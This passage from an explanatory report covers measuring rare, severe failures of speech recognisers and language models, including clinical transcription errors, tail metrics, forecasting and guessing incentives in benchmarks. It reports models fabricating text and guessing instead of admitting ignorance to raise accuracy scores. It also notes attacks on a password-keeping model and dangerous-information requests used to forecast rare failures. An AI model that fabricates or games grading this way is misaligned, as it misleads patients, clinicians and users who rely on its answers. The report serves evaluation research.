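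Developers can train a model to notice negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) trained two existing models to do this. Similarity scores from one of them correlated at 0.72 with the ratings in a test set about negation. But negation is only one way to reverse or corrupt a clinical fact. For example, a sentence about 8 units of insulin is also very similar to one about 80 units.

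### What clinicians thought of the errors

*WER is Unaware* is the most direct test of whether any of these scores track clinical harm. Of its 298 patient utterances, 123 came from real follow-up calls made by Ufonia's automated voice agent after cataract surgery, and 175 came from mock GP consultations. Google's recogniser transcribed the calls, and Deepgram's transcribed the consultations.

Two clinicians read each transcript, the correct version, and the preceding exchange. They judged whether the transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. They gave the same label 79% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54. Most disagreements were over whether an error had no impact or a minimal one. The clinicians then met and agreed on a final label for each case.

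The researchers compared these labels with 28 existing scores from three families: edit counts such as WER, scores that count shared runs of words or letters, and meaning-based scores. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a score puts every pair of errors in the same order as the clinicians and 0 if there is no relationship. Ignoring the sign, which depends only on whether a high score is good or bad, some of the results were:

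| Score | Family | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| WER | Edit counts | 0.21 |
| Character error rate | Edit counts | 0.23 |
| BLEU-4 (shared runs of up to four words) | Shared runs | 0.13 |
| chrF (shared runs of letters) | Shared runs | 0.29 |
| SeMaScore | Meaning | 0.22 |
| BERTScore | Meaning | 0.23 |
| Phukon and colleagues' combined score | Meaning | 0.39 |
| Entailment, best version | Meaning | 0.42 |

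Meaning-based scores were the best of three weak families, but their results varied. BERTScore and SeMaScore were barely better than WER and no better than counting letters. The higher results came mostly from scores that check whether one text implies the other. That makes sense, because a contradiction can lower such a score even when the wording is nearly identical.

Even entailment failed on the transcript described earlier, where "not throat" became "not so" and the patient's denial of a throat symptom was lost. Its BERTScore was 0.97, compared with 0.89 for the harmless transcript that wrote "sitting" for "feeling". All 28 scores rated the dangerous transcript better. The researchers picked this pair to show the problem, so it isn't typical, but it does show that the scores lack context. The patient was short of breath, and the doctor had just asked whether their throat was closing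 up, a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The clinicians could read that question, but the scores used only the patient's reply.

The paper instead uses an LLM judge that also reads the preceding exchange. The SMART method of Gu and colleagues similarly uses context to grade severity. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro label 218 training cases, examine its mistakes and rewrite its instructions. They kept the versions that worked best on 30 other cases. The scoring penalised the model most for labelling a significant error as harmless.

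On the 50 remaining cases, the judge matched the final labels 90% of the time (95% confidence interval 82% to 96%). The two clinicians' original labels matched the final ones 94% and 80% of the time. Since the final labels came from the same clinicians, the comparison if anything favours them over the judge. The judge was also both developed and tested against these two people's opinions. Both were eye specialists, though more than half of the utterances came from general practice.

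The result depends on the model as well as the instructions. Averaged over five runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.79 with the final labels, while GPT-5 had 0.46 with the same instructions. The researchers had tuned the instructions on Gemini, which may explain part of the gap.

Several other features of the study limit what it says about ordinary transcripts:

- The researchers left out every utterance that the recogniser had transcribed perfectly, and deliberately added GP utterances with WERs of 40% or more. The average WER was 51%. A judge that works well on this mixture could still raise many false alarms on a normal set of mostly good transcripts.
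- The extra high-error utterances all had WERs below 100%, so this part of the sample excluded the longest fabrications.
- The judge's published scores imply that only 11 to 13 of the 50 test cases were significant errors. It labelled 11 of them correctly, which is too few to show how often it would miss a dangerous one.
- Six of the ten authors work for Ufonia, which sells clinical voice agents and has an interest in showing that it can check them automatically. The researchers have released the labels for the GP consultations, but the real patient calls remain private.

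The judge also needs a correct transcript, so a hospital could use it to choose between systems on test recordings but not to check its everyday records.

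## How many tests a rare failure needs

No score can count a failure that doesn't happen during the test. Suppose a recogniser invents a sentence in one of every 10,000 recordings, and a hospital tries it on 500. There is a 95% chance that none of the transcripts contains an invented sentence. In that case, WER, a severity scale and a clinician reading every line would all miss the problem.

### The chance of seeing nothing

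Let p be the chance that a system fails on any one recording, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − p. If failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, these chances multiply:

chance of no failures in n recordings = (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% failure rate and 100 recordings, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. More than a third of such tests would find nothing wrong. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05. With ln for the natural logarithm:

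n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| True failure rate | Recordings for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Audio, at ten seconds each | Recordings to measure the rate to within about a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours | 99,900 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 83 hours | 1 million |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 832 hours | 10 million |

The same equation also gives an upper limit for a test that finds no failures. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3:

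upper limit = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 recordings without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In the comparison of Whisper with its rivals, a system with no fabrications in 187 segments could have a true rate of up to 1.6%.

Measuring a rate takes far more recordings than seeing one failure, as the last column of the table shows. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use the standard error, which is the typical gap between a measured rate and the true one:

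standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million trials. Comparing two systems also takes many recordings when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 recordings per system. For rates of 0.01% and 0.02%, the tester needs about 235,000 per system.

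These numbers hold only if the tester recognises every failure. A detector that catches only half of them doubles the number of recordings needed to find one, and its false alarms give the tester more recordings to check.

### When failures come in clusters

Test recordings are often related. Zolkepli notes that a dozen segments can come from one phone call, and therefore keeps all the segments of a call together when dividing data between training and testing. If a bad line or a hesitant speaker causes the failures, twelve segments of one call give much less information than twelve separate calls. A common correction is:

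effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of segments per call, and r is the correlation between failures in the same call. For example, a test might cover 300 segments from 25 calls and produce no failures. If r is 0.1, the segments are equivalent to about 143 independent segments, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 2.1%. If r is 1, so that a call's segments either all fail or all succeed, the test has only 25 independent trials and the limit is about 11%.

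Rerunning the same recordings is also a poor substitute for testing new ones. In the study of Whisper by Koenecke and colleagues, a segment that failed in one run had about an 80% chance of failing in the other. Suppose 1% of recordings always cause a failure and the rest never do. Running 100 recordings three times leaves a 37% chance of seeing no failure, the same as running them once. Running 300 different recordings would reduce that chance to 5%.

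Language models can fail just as selectively. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school maths problems, making about 100,000 versions of each. On one problem about juggling balls, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model had about 82% of its failures when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Someone who tested only one version, however many times, would probably miss the failure or think it affected every version.

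Repeated runs help when a system fails on the same input only some of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a method that first runs every prompt a few times. The method then uses the results, and similarities between prompts, to decide which prompts to run again among those that haven't clearly failed.

### Reporting the worst cases

A test large enough to contain failures can still hide them in its average. Tail measures describe the worst results separately. Two of them need only one run of each recording:

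- A high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, is the score that only the worst 1% of transcripts exceed.
- The mean of the worst 1% averages the scores of those transcripts.

Both can be applied to systems A and B from the earlier example, which each transcribed 1,000 utterances with a WER of 5.0%. System B made fewer minor errors but invented ten sentences. If the minor errors fall at random, the results are roughly:

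| WER of individual utterances | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 99th percentile | 25% | 25% to 33% |
| 99.5th percentile | 25% | at least 83% |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 27% | 88% |

The 99th percentile barely separates the systems because system B's fabrications are exactly the 1% of outputs above it. The mean of the worst 1% avoids this problem, but here it depends on only ten utterances, so it could change a lot with a different test set.

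Two other measures need several attempts at each task. One is the worst of k attempts, which takes the lowest of k scores for each task and averages these over all tasks. OpenAI used it in HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring guides written by doctors. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), performance on HealthBench fell by a third in the worst case.

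The other measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed it for customer service agents, which are language models that can look up and change orders or bookings. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times:

pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of the n attempts)

For a task with six successes in eight attempts, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The final figure is the average over all tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test several answers and keep the best, but a customer usually gets only one answer.

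Suppose two more recognisers, C and D, each transcribe 100 recordings four times, and 90% of their transcripts are acceptable. Recogniser C fails on the same ten recordings every time. Recogniser D has a 10% chance of failing on any attempt.

| | Recogniser C | Recogniser D |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| All four attempts succeed (pass^4) | 90% | 66% |
| At least one succeeds (pass@4) | 90% | 99.99% |
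| All four give the same verdict | 100% | 66% |

If an acceptable transcript scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the worst score from four attempts gives the same figures as pass^4. The last row of the table is based on *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning. It reports agreement between attempts because pass^k can't distinguish a system whose results vary from one that is consistently wrong.

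A lower pass^k doesn't always mean more danger. In a single run, each recogniser fails on one recording in ten. Recogniser D's failures may even be easier to catch, because a second run will usually give a different result. Koenecke and colleagues relied on such differences to find Whisper's fabrications.

Real systems fall between these extremes. In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, a model now long outdated, completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight. Its success rate must therefore have been high on some tasks and low on others.

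Tests with a small k are also unlikely to catch very rare failures. If a model fails on a task once in 1,000 attempts, ten attempts have a 1% chance of including a failure.

### The tail of which score?

Which results a tail measure counts as worst depends on the scale it uses, and WER is a poor scale for harm. If system B's ten invented sentences were harmless repetitions of the same length, every figure in its column would be unchanged. A blank transcript would score worse than one with an invented diagnosis, and a transcript missing only the word "not" would rarely fall in the worst 1%. Pass^k has a similar problem, since someone has to decide which errors count as failures.

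One way to include severity is to give riskier test questions more weight. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, weighted 2,069 medical questions from 1 to 5 by clinical risk. Across six models, performance fell by 13.3% in high-risk scenarios. They also reported the worst of up to ten answers. Some of the researchers work for Medlinker, which makes the top-scoring model.

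Another option is to grade the failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give each broken rule a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, take the worst one in each task and calculate:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a broken rule × average severity in those tasks)

The overall reliability score excludes safety because averaging would hide the failures of an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time. But the safety score is also an average, so an agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks and one with the gravest violations in 1% both score 0.99.

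*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats the probability of failure, the rate of events and their expected severity as separate things to assess. For speech recognition, that could mean publishing the share of recordings with a serious error, the number of such errors per hour and their severity grades, instead of multiplying them into a single score.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

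Even a test without failures can contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these to predict the worst failures among a much larger number of queries. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model gives the unwanted response, either from the probabilities it assigns to words or by sampling many responses.
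2. Take the ten highest probabilities and convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

On this plot, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. If the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

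The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, that the line stays straight far beyond the data, and that the ten riskiest test queries resemble the riskiest real ones.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method on requests to Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and was too low 72% of the time.

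They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 3 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 95%.

The forecasts can fail badly if the test lacks a rare but risky kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) created this situation in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using a model that was supposed to keep a password secret. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. By the formula above, a test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line describes only the weaker attacks. A simulated deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

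The forecast was also too low on real user prompts marked as toxic, for all eleven language models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested. They propose training models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60, but the language models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems.

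Neither study tested speech recognition. A forecast for a recogniser would face the same difficulty if its test recordings contained no long silences.

### Tests designed to trigger failures

Testers can find failures faster by choosing recordings that are likely to cause them. Zolkepli searched several collections for two signs of failure: a word or part of a word repeated at least six times in a row, and text written where a speech detector found no voice. The last column below is calculated from the published rates, assuming that clips fail independently.

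| Collection | Clips with a sign of trouble | Clips for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSet (YouTube, heavy background noise) | 54.70% | 4 |
| AMI (meetings, distant microphones) | 2.94% | about 100 |
| GigaSpeech (podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech) | 0.41% | about 730 |
| VoxPopuli (parliament) | 0.05% | about 6,000 |
| People's Speech, clean portion | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

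GigaSpeech and AudioSet both include YouTube audio, so part of the gap between them probably comes from trimming the recordings to speech. The lowest rate is uncertain because it comes from a single clip out of 8,000. The search also misses invented text in the middle of ordinary speech, unless the text repeats in a loop.

Silence and noise have another advantage. Since any text counts as a fabrication, the tester needs neither a reference transcript nor a judge.

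But the failure rate depends heavily on how long the tester makes the recordings. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* cut or extended 200 sounds to different lengths. Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 52.1% of the one-second clips, 11.6% of the ten-second clips and 62.3% of the thirty-second clips.

Loops and known stock phrases appeared in 0.3% of transcripts when the researchers added one-second sounds around the speech, and in 44.5% when the added sounds lasted thirty seconds. They tested 416,000 combinations, but all the speech came from the same 80 recordings, so the results are better evidence of the effect of the added sounds than of differences between speakers.

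Such tests are well suited to comparing fixes. In a related experiment with new sounds, these failures fell from 21.3% to 0.2% when Whisper received only the parts that the speech detector SileroVAD had identified as speech. When failures are this common, a modest test can reveal the improvement.

None of these percentages is a field rate, meaning the rate in everyday use. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, report 86.88% for Whisper large-v3 on their speech-free test set, while other researchers have reported figures from 40.3% to 99.97% for the same model. Koenecke and colleagues found fabrications in only about 1% of interview segments. To calculate a field rate, a tester must know how common each kind of recording is. With s for its share of everyday recordings and f for its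 failure rate:

field rate = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …

Suppose a recogniser fails on 40% of silent clips and 0.5% of clips with speech. Its overall failure rate at a clinic would be about 0.9% if 1% of the clinic's clips are silent, and about 4.5% if 10% are. A test on silent clips alone can't show which of these rates a clinic has.

Testers can estimate the overall failure rate from a targeted test by reweighting its results, if they know how much more often each input appears in the test than in the ordinary mix. Kim and colleagues use a program that learns which versions of a maths problem cause failures, tests those more often and then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If a fraction appears in 1% of ordinary versions but 50% of targeted ones, each failure with that fraction counts as 0.02 of a failure. In the best case, this method reduced the number of model runs by a factor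 of 156. On one problem, they also found that two models with accuracy above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples responses from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then reweights them to estimate how often the normal version would give a harmful response.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of severe failures in stages, measuring severity by a response's length or repetitiveness. For example, the researchers might find the length that 10% of responses exceed, search among similar prompts for the longest 10% of those long responses, and multiply the two shares to get a probability of 1%. This gives a probability for each level of severity. But a program generates the prompts, and the researchers warn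 that the results don't estimate how often such failures occur in real use.

The most direct way to forecast how often a model will fail in use is to test it on ordinary traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations from earlier versions of ChatGPT and had a new model write the next response. They compared the results with those from a set of difficult prompts that had previously caused failures. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

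The simulation was less accurate at forecasting actual rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for a type of misbehaviour whose actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service. A hospital could do the same kind of test by running its recent recordings through a new recogniser, provided it had kept the audio.

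Even a large sample of ordinary traffic can miss a rare failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

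## Whether the lessons carry over to general-purpose models

Several methods for finding rare failures come from research on chatbots, whose average scores share three weaknesses with word error rate (WER). Most benchmarks give one point per question, so getting a film's release year wrong lowers the score as much as getting a dose wrong. A few terrible answers barely change an average over thousands of questions. If such answers are rare enough, the test may not produce any.

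The remedies carry over less easily, because they rely on features of speech recognition that many other tasks lack:

- A person can write down the correct transcript in advance, but nobody can write down the one correct cover letter.
- Speech comes in words, which are a natural unit for an error rate. A page of advice could contain one false claim or five, depending on how the grader divides it up.
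- Two correct transcripts of a recording are nearly identical, but two good summaries of a meeting may have few words in common.
- The transcript of a medical visit has a fairly predictable reader. A chatbot may give the same answer to a pharmacist and to a confused patient.

*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, warns that wrong information carries different risks for a patient with a cognitive impairment, or an overwhelmed caregiver, than for an adult who understands health information well. Only two of the studies measured how often the models fabricated anything.

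Translation is the task most like speech recognition. Summarizing medical information is less similar, and answering open questions in a chatbot may differ from speech recognition in all four ways.

### Translation

A translation system, like a speech recogniser, starts from a source that determines what the output should mean. Test sets often include a human translation as the reference, but a different translation can be just as good. Counting edits against one reference therefore penalises good alternative wording as well as real errors.

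Many researchers instead ask professional translators to mark each error and grade its severity, using a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The weights vary between versions. In a version Google researchers published in 2021, most minor errors add 1 penalty point, minor punctuation errors add 0.1 and most major errors add 5. A translation that is unrelated to the source, or too garbled for anyone to list its errors separately, gets 25 penalty points.

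Suppose systems A and B from the earlier example were translation systems. System A makes 600 minor errors, while system B makes 500 and also fabricates text ten times. Which one scores worse depends on the form the fabrications take:

| System B's ten fabrications | Penalty for system A | Penalty for system B | Worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole translations unrelated to the source (25 each) | 600 | 750 | B |
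| One invented sentence in an otherwise good translation (5 each) | 600 | 550 | A |

A single invented sentence in an otherwise accurate text is easy to believe, so it may well be more dangerous to readers than a translation unrelated to its source, which often looks out of place.

Grading by hand is slow, so developers also train neural networks to predict human grades. These predictions can be unreliable. For example, SITAR's trained scorer gave overlapping results for the two most serious kinds of speech recognition error. A learned translation score could likewise match human grades closely on ordinary errors but be unreliable on fabricated text, so developers would need to test it separately on fabricated translations.

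### Summaries of medical visits

A summary has no single correct wording, but a grader can check each sentence against the source. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 450 notes in this way. Language models had written the notes from transcripts of consultations. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a fabrication. The clinicians judged 84 of these (44%) to be major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

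Because the models worked from transcripts, these errors arose when the software wrote the note. The Ontario audit of AI scribes couldn't distinguish such errors from speech recognition errors.

The choice of unit strongly affects how serious these results sound. A rate of 1.47% per sentence is equivalent to about 42 fabrications per 100 notes, about 19 of them major. Speech researchers face the same choice when they divide by words, recordings or hours. But summaries add a complication, because a model can lower its rate per sentence by writing more harmless sentences.

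Counting only fabrications would also have missed most of the serious errors. The clinicians found that the notes left out 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, or 3.45% of all the sentences spoken. They judged 286 of these omissions (17%) to be major, more than three times the number of major fabrications.

All seven authors worked for Tortus AI, a London company that makes an AI scribe. They report that better prompts and workflows reduced major errors below published rates for human note-takers, a result that helps to sell their product. The overall error rates combine 18 set-ups, including some the team later improved, so they don't describe any one product.

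Other studies report very different rates, ranging from 1.47% to 61.6% according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for research on medical summaries. Some of that spread is probably because researchers count different things and divide by different totals. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which had analysed the risks to patients.

Short errors can be as serious in a summary as in a transcript. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested how well models extracted information from reports of operations to remove blood clots from arteries in the brain. It found hallucinations in 23% to 25% of cases, and about 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side for the blood vessel. Writing "left" for "right" changes only one word, so it would hardly affect a score based on shared words or similar meaning.

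Averaging doctors' ratings can also hide bad results. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a 2024 study, compared notes written by a language model with physicians' notes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's notes averaged 4.00 for completeness and the physicians' notes 4.16, which the study describes as a comparable range. But 12 of the 150 ratings for the model's notes were a 2, compared with 3 of 150 for the physicians'. The printed averages also don't quite match the individual ratings, which average 3.89 for the model and 4.21 for the physicians, a gap twice as large as the printed one.

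Some studies already report harm separately. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, which tests advice on treating strokes, grades harmfulness on a three-point scale alongside accuracy, fabrications and omissions. The researchers can do this because they know who would use the advice and for what.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Many questions people ask chatbots have one correct answer but no source document to check it against. A model that doesn't know the answer can guess or admit it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests encourage guessing.

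Suppose a model doesn't know the birthdays of 1,000 people. If it answers "I don't know" every time, its accuracy is 0%. If it guesses a date for each person, it will get about three right and about 997 wrong, so its accuracy will be about 0.3% and it will rank higher. WER has a similar bias, because inventing words never raises the error rate more than leaving out the same number.

When answers are graded by accuracy, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of right-or-wrong grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing a fabrication.

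They propose telling the model in each question how confident it needs to be before answering. With t for that threshold, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 (although the paper prints it as 2), and 90% gives 9.

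Kalai and colleagues want these penalties added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They argue that a separate test for fabrications would have little influence if guessing still raised a model's score on all the others. They show that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, but not how much of the guessing by real models this explains. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which competes on these benchmarks.

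The penalties also don't measure severity. At a threshold of 90%, a model loses 9 points whether it gets a birthday or a dose wrong. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but they call this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Unlike a hospital testing a scribe, the maker of a public chatbot doesn't know all three.

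### Guessing rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a score for guessing. Its test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks factual questions about subjects such as health, law, business and software. What the company calls the "hallucination rate" is:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. To find out how many wrong answers a user would get, one also needs the accuracy:

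wrong answers per 100 questions = (100 − accuracy) × guessing rate

Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a guessing rate of 11%, so it gave about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions (42 × 0.11). The table gives results for five leading models, with the Gemini models run at "high" effort and the others at "max".

| Model | Guessing rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
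|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | between about 65% and 79% | 12 to 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2 |

The rates for Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Figures marked "about" are estimated from each model's net score, which is the number of correct answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy is a range because the company's announcement gives only its rank, which is second to Fable 5.2.

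The guessing rate and the number of wrong answers can rank models differently. Fable 5.2 guesses more readily than Opus 5.5 when it doesn't know the answer, but it knows the answer more often, so it gives fewer wrong answers overall. Both guess far more than the Gemini models, whose caution leaves many more questions unanswered.

A low guessing rate alone doesn't show that a model is useful, because a system that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%. The rate also depends on the settings. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon's is only 4% at medium effort.

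Accuracy alone can hide guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 10 more questions correctly per 100 than Gemini 4 Argon, but also gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

The net score includes both, but it can hide the difference between them. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares Argon with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an older version of the test:

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
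| Net score | 42 | 43 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 63% |
| Guessing rate | 15% | 51% |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 7.5 | 19 |

These models are a real counterpart to systems A and B. Their net scores are nearly equal, but GPT-6 Astra gives about two and a half times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Argon. It also gives 13 more correct answers per 100 questions, which offsets the wrong ones in the net score. The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to Kalai and colleagues' threshold of 50%. If it subtracted more than about 1.14 points, Gemini 4 Argon would score higher.

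Guessing has even less influence on the company's overall Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. According to Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 5 (2026), accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and avoiding wrong guesses for 5%. At a 5% weight, the 48-percentage-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon amounts to only about 2.4 points on the index.

None of these figures measures how severe an error is. A wrong answer about a novel's publication date counts as much as one about a drug interaction. Artificial Analysis publishes net scores by subject, so a clinic could look only at the health score. That is a crude substitute for grading errors by severity, since some health questions matter much more than others.

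### Questions about sound

Some general-purpose models accept recordings as well as text, so a user can ask what instrument is playing or why a speaker sounds upset. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these models with open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer.

The benchmark has 3,000 clips, divided equally between music, speech and other sounds. Another language model wrote four questions about each clip, all designed to elicit fabrications. Half are about the recording itself, such as how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell. The other half ask for outside information that may be false or impossible to obtain, such as which microphone someone used to record breaking glass. A model passes if it answers correctly, points out the false assumption or responds that it can't tell.

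A reference answer wouldn't cover all these possibilities, so each question has a rubric describing which responses are acceptable and which count as hallucinations. An LLM judge reads the rubric, the model's response and a written description of the clip, and can search the web for evidence. It checks the whole response, so a correct answer with an invented detail still fails. Earlier benchmarks of this kind mostly used yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which can't reveal such details.

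Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash fabricated something in 36.5% of its responses to questions designed to induce fabrication, such as how often a doorbell meows. Few people ask such questions, so the model's fabrication rate in ordinary use can't be read from this figure. The same limit applies to tests of speech recognisers on silent clips.

The judge has two likely weaknesses:

- It relies on a description of the recording and doesn't hear the sound. Some of the speech clips have only a transcript as their description. If a model correctly mentioned a cough in the background, the judge would have nothing to confirm it.
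- The researchers used human labels for 1,000 responses to revise the rubrics and the judge's instructions, and took the judge's worked examples from the same set. The judge's agreement with these labels may therefore overstate how well it handles new responses.

The verdict is also either "grounded" or "hallucinated", so inventing two meows counts as much as inventing a threat in a recorded phone call. The hallucination error rate (HER) for speech doesn't measure severity either.

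### Which speech remedies still work

The remedies from speech recognition depend on different things, so some transfer better than others.

| Remedy | Use with general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Counting fabrications | Works well if there is a document or recording to check against. Otherwise the grader has to find evidence for each claim. |
| Weighting by severity | Works if graders know who will use the answer and for what. |
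| Comparing meaning with a reference | Suits translation. For open questions, a good answer may differ in meaning from the reference. |
| LLM judge | Can follow a rubric, so it needs no single correct answer, but it makes mistakes of its own. |
| Worst-of-k scores and forecasting | Carry over directly, since they need only a score for each answer. They inherit any flaws in that score. |

LLM judges are the most flexible of these, but they are hard to check. Even when GPT-4o mini had a correct transcript to compare against, most of its flags on difficult speech recordings were wrong, and judging an open-ended answer without a reference is harder.

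Some benchmarks for professional work avoid averaging within a task. GDP.pdf tests models on long documents and has 1,275 criteria written by experts. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria, and the best result in September 2026 was 33.2%, by GPT-6 Astra. This prevents many easy points from hiding one bad mistake. But a model that makes a minor omission gets no credit for the task, the same as one that invents a figure.

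In the Harvey LAB-AA benchmark of legal work, a piece of work that passes every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, according to Artificial Analysis. This rule takes severity into account, since a harmless invention shouldn't count as material. The rule is also easier to apply than a set of numerical weights, because the judges have to recognise only one kind of grave error.

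The rule resembles SITAR's, which scores an utterance by its worst error, and it has the same limit. Once the benchmark averages over tasks, a brief that cites an invented court case lowers the average no more than one that leaves out a required clause. The benchmark also has only 120 tasks, so if a model invented a case in one of every 1,000 pieces of work, a single run through all the tasks would have an 89% chance of containing no invented cases.

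### The case for averages

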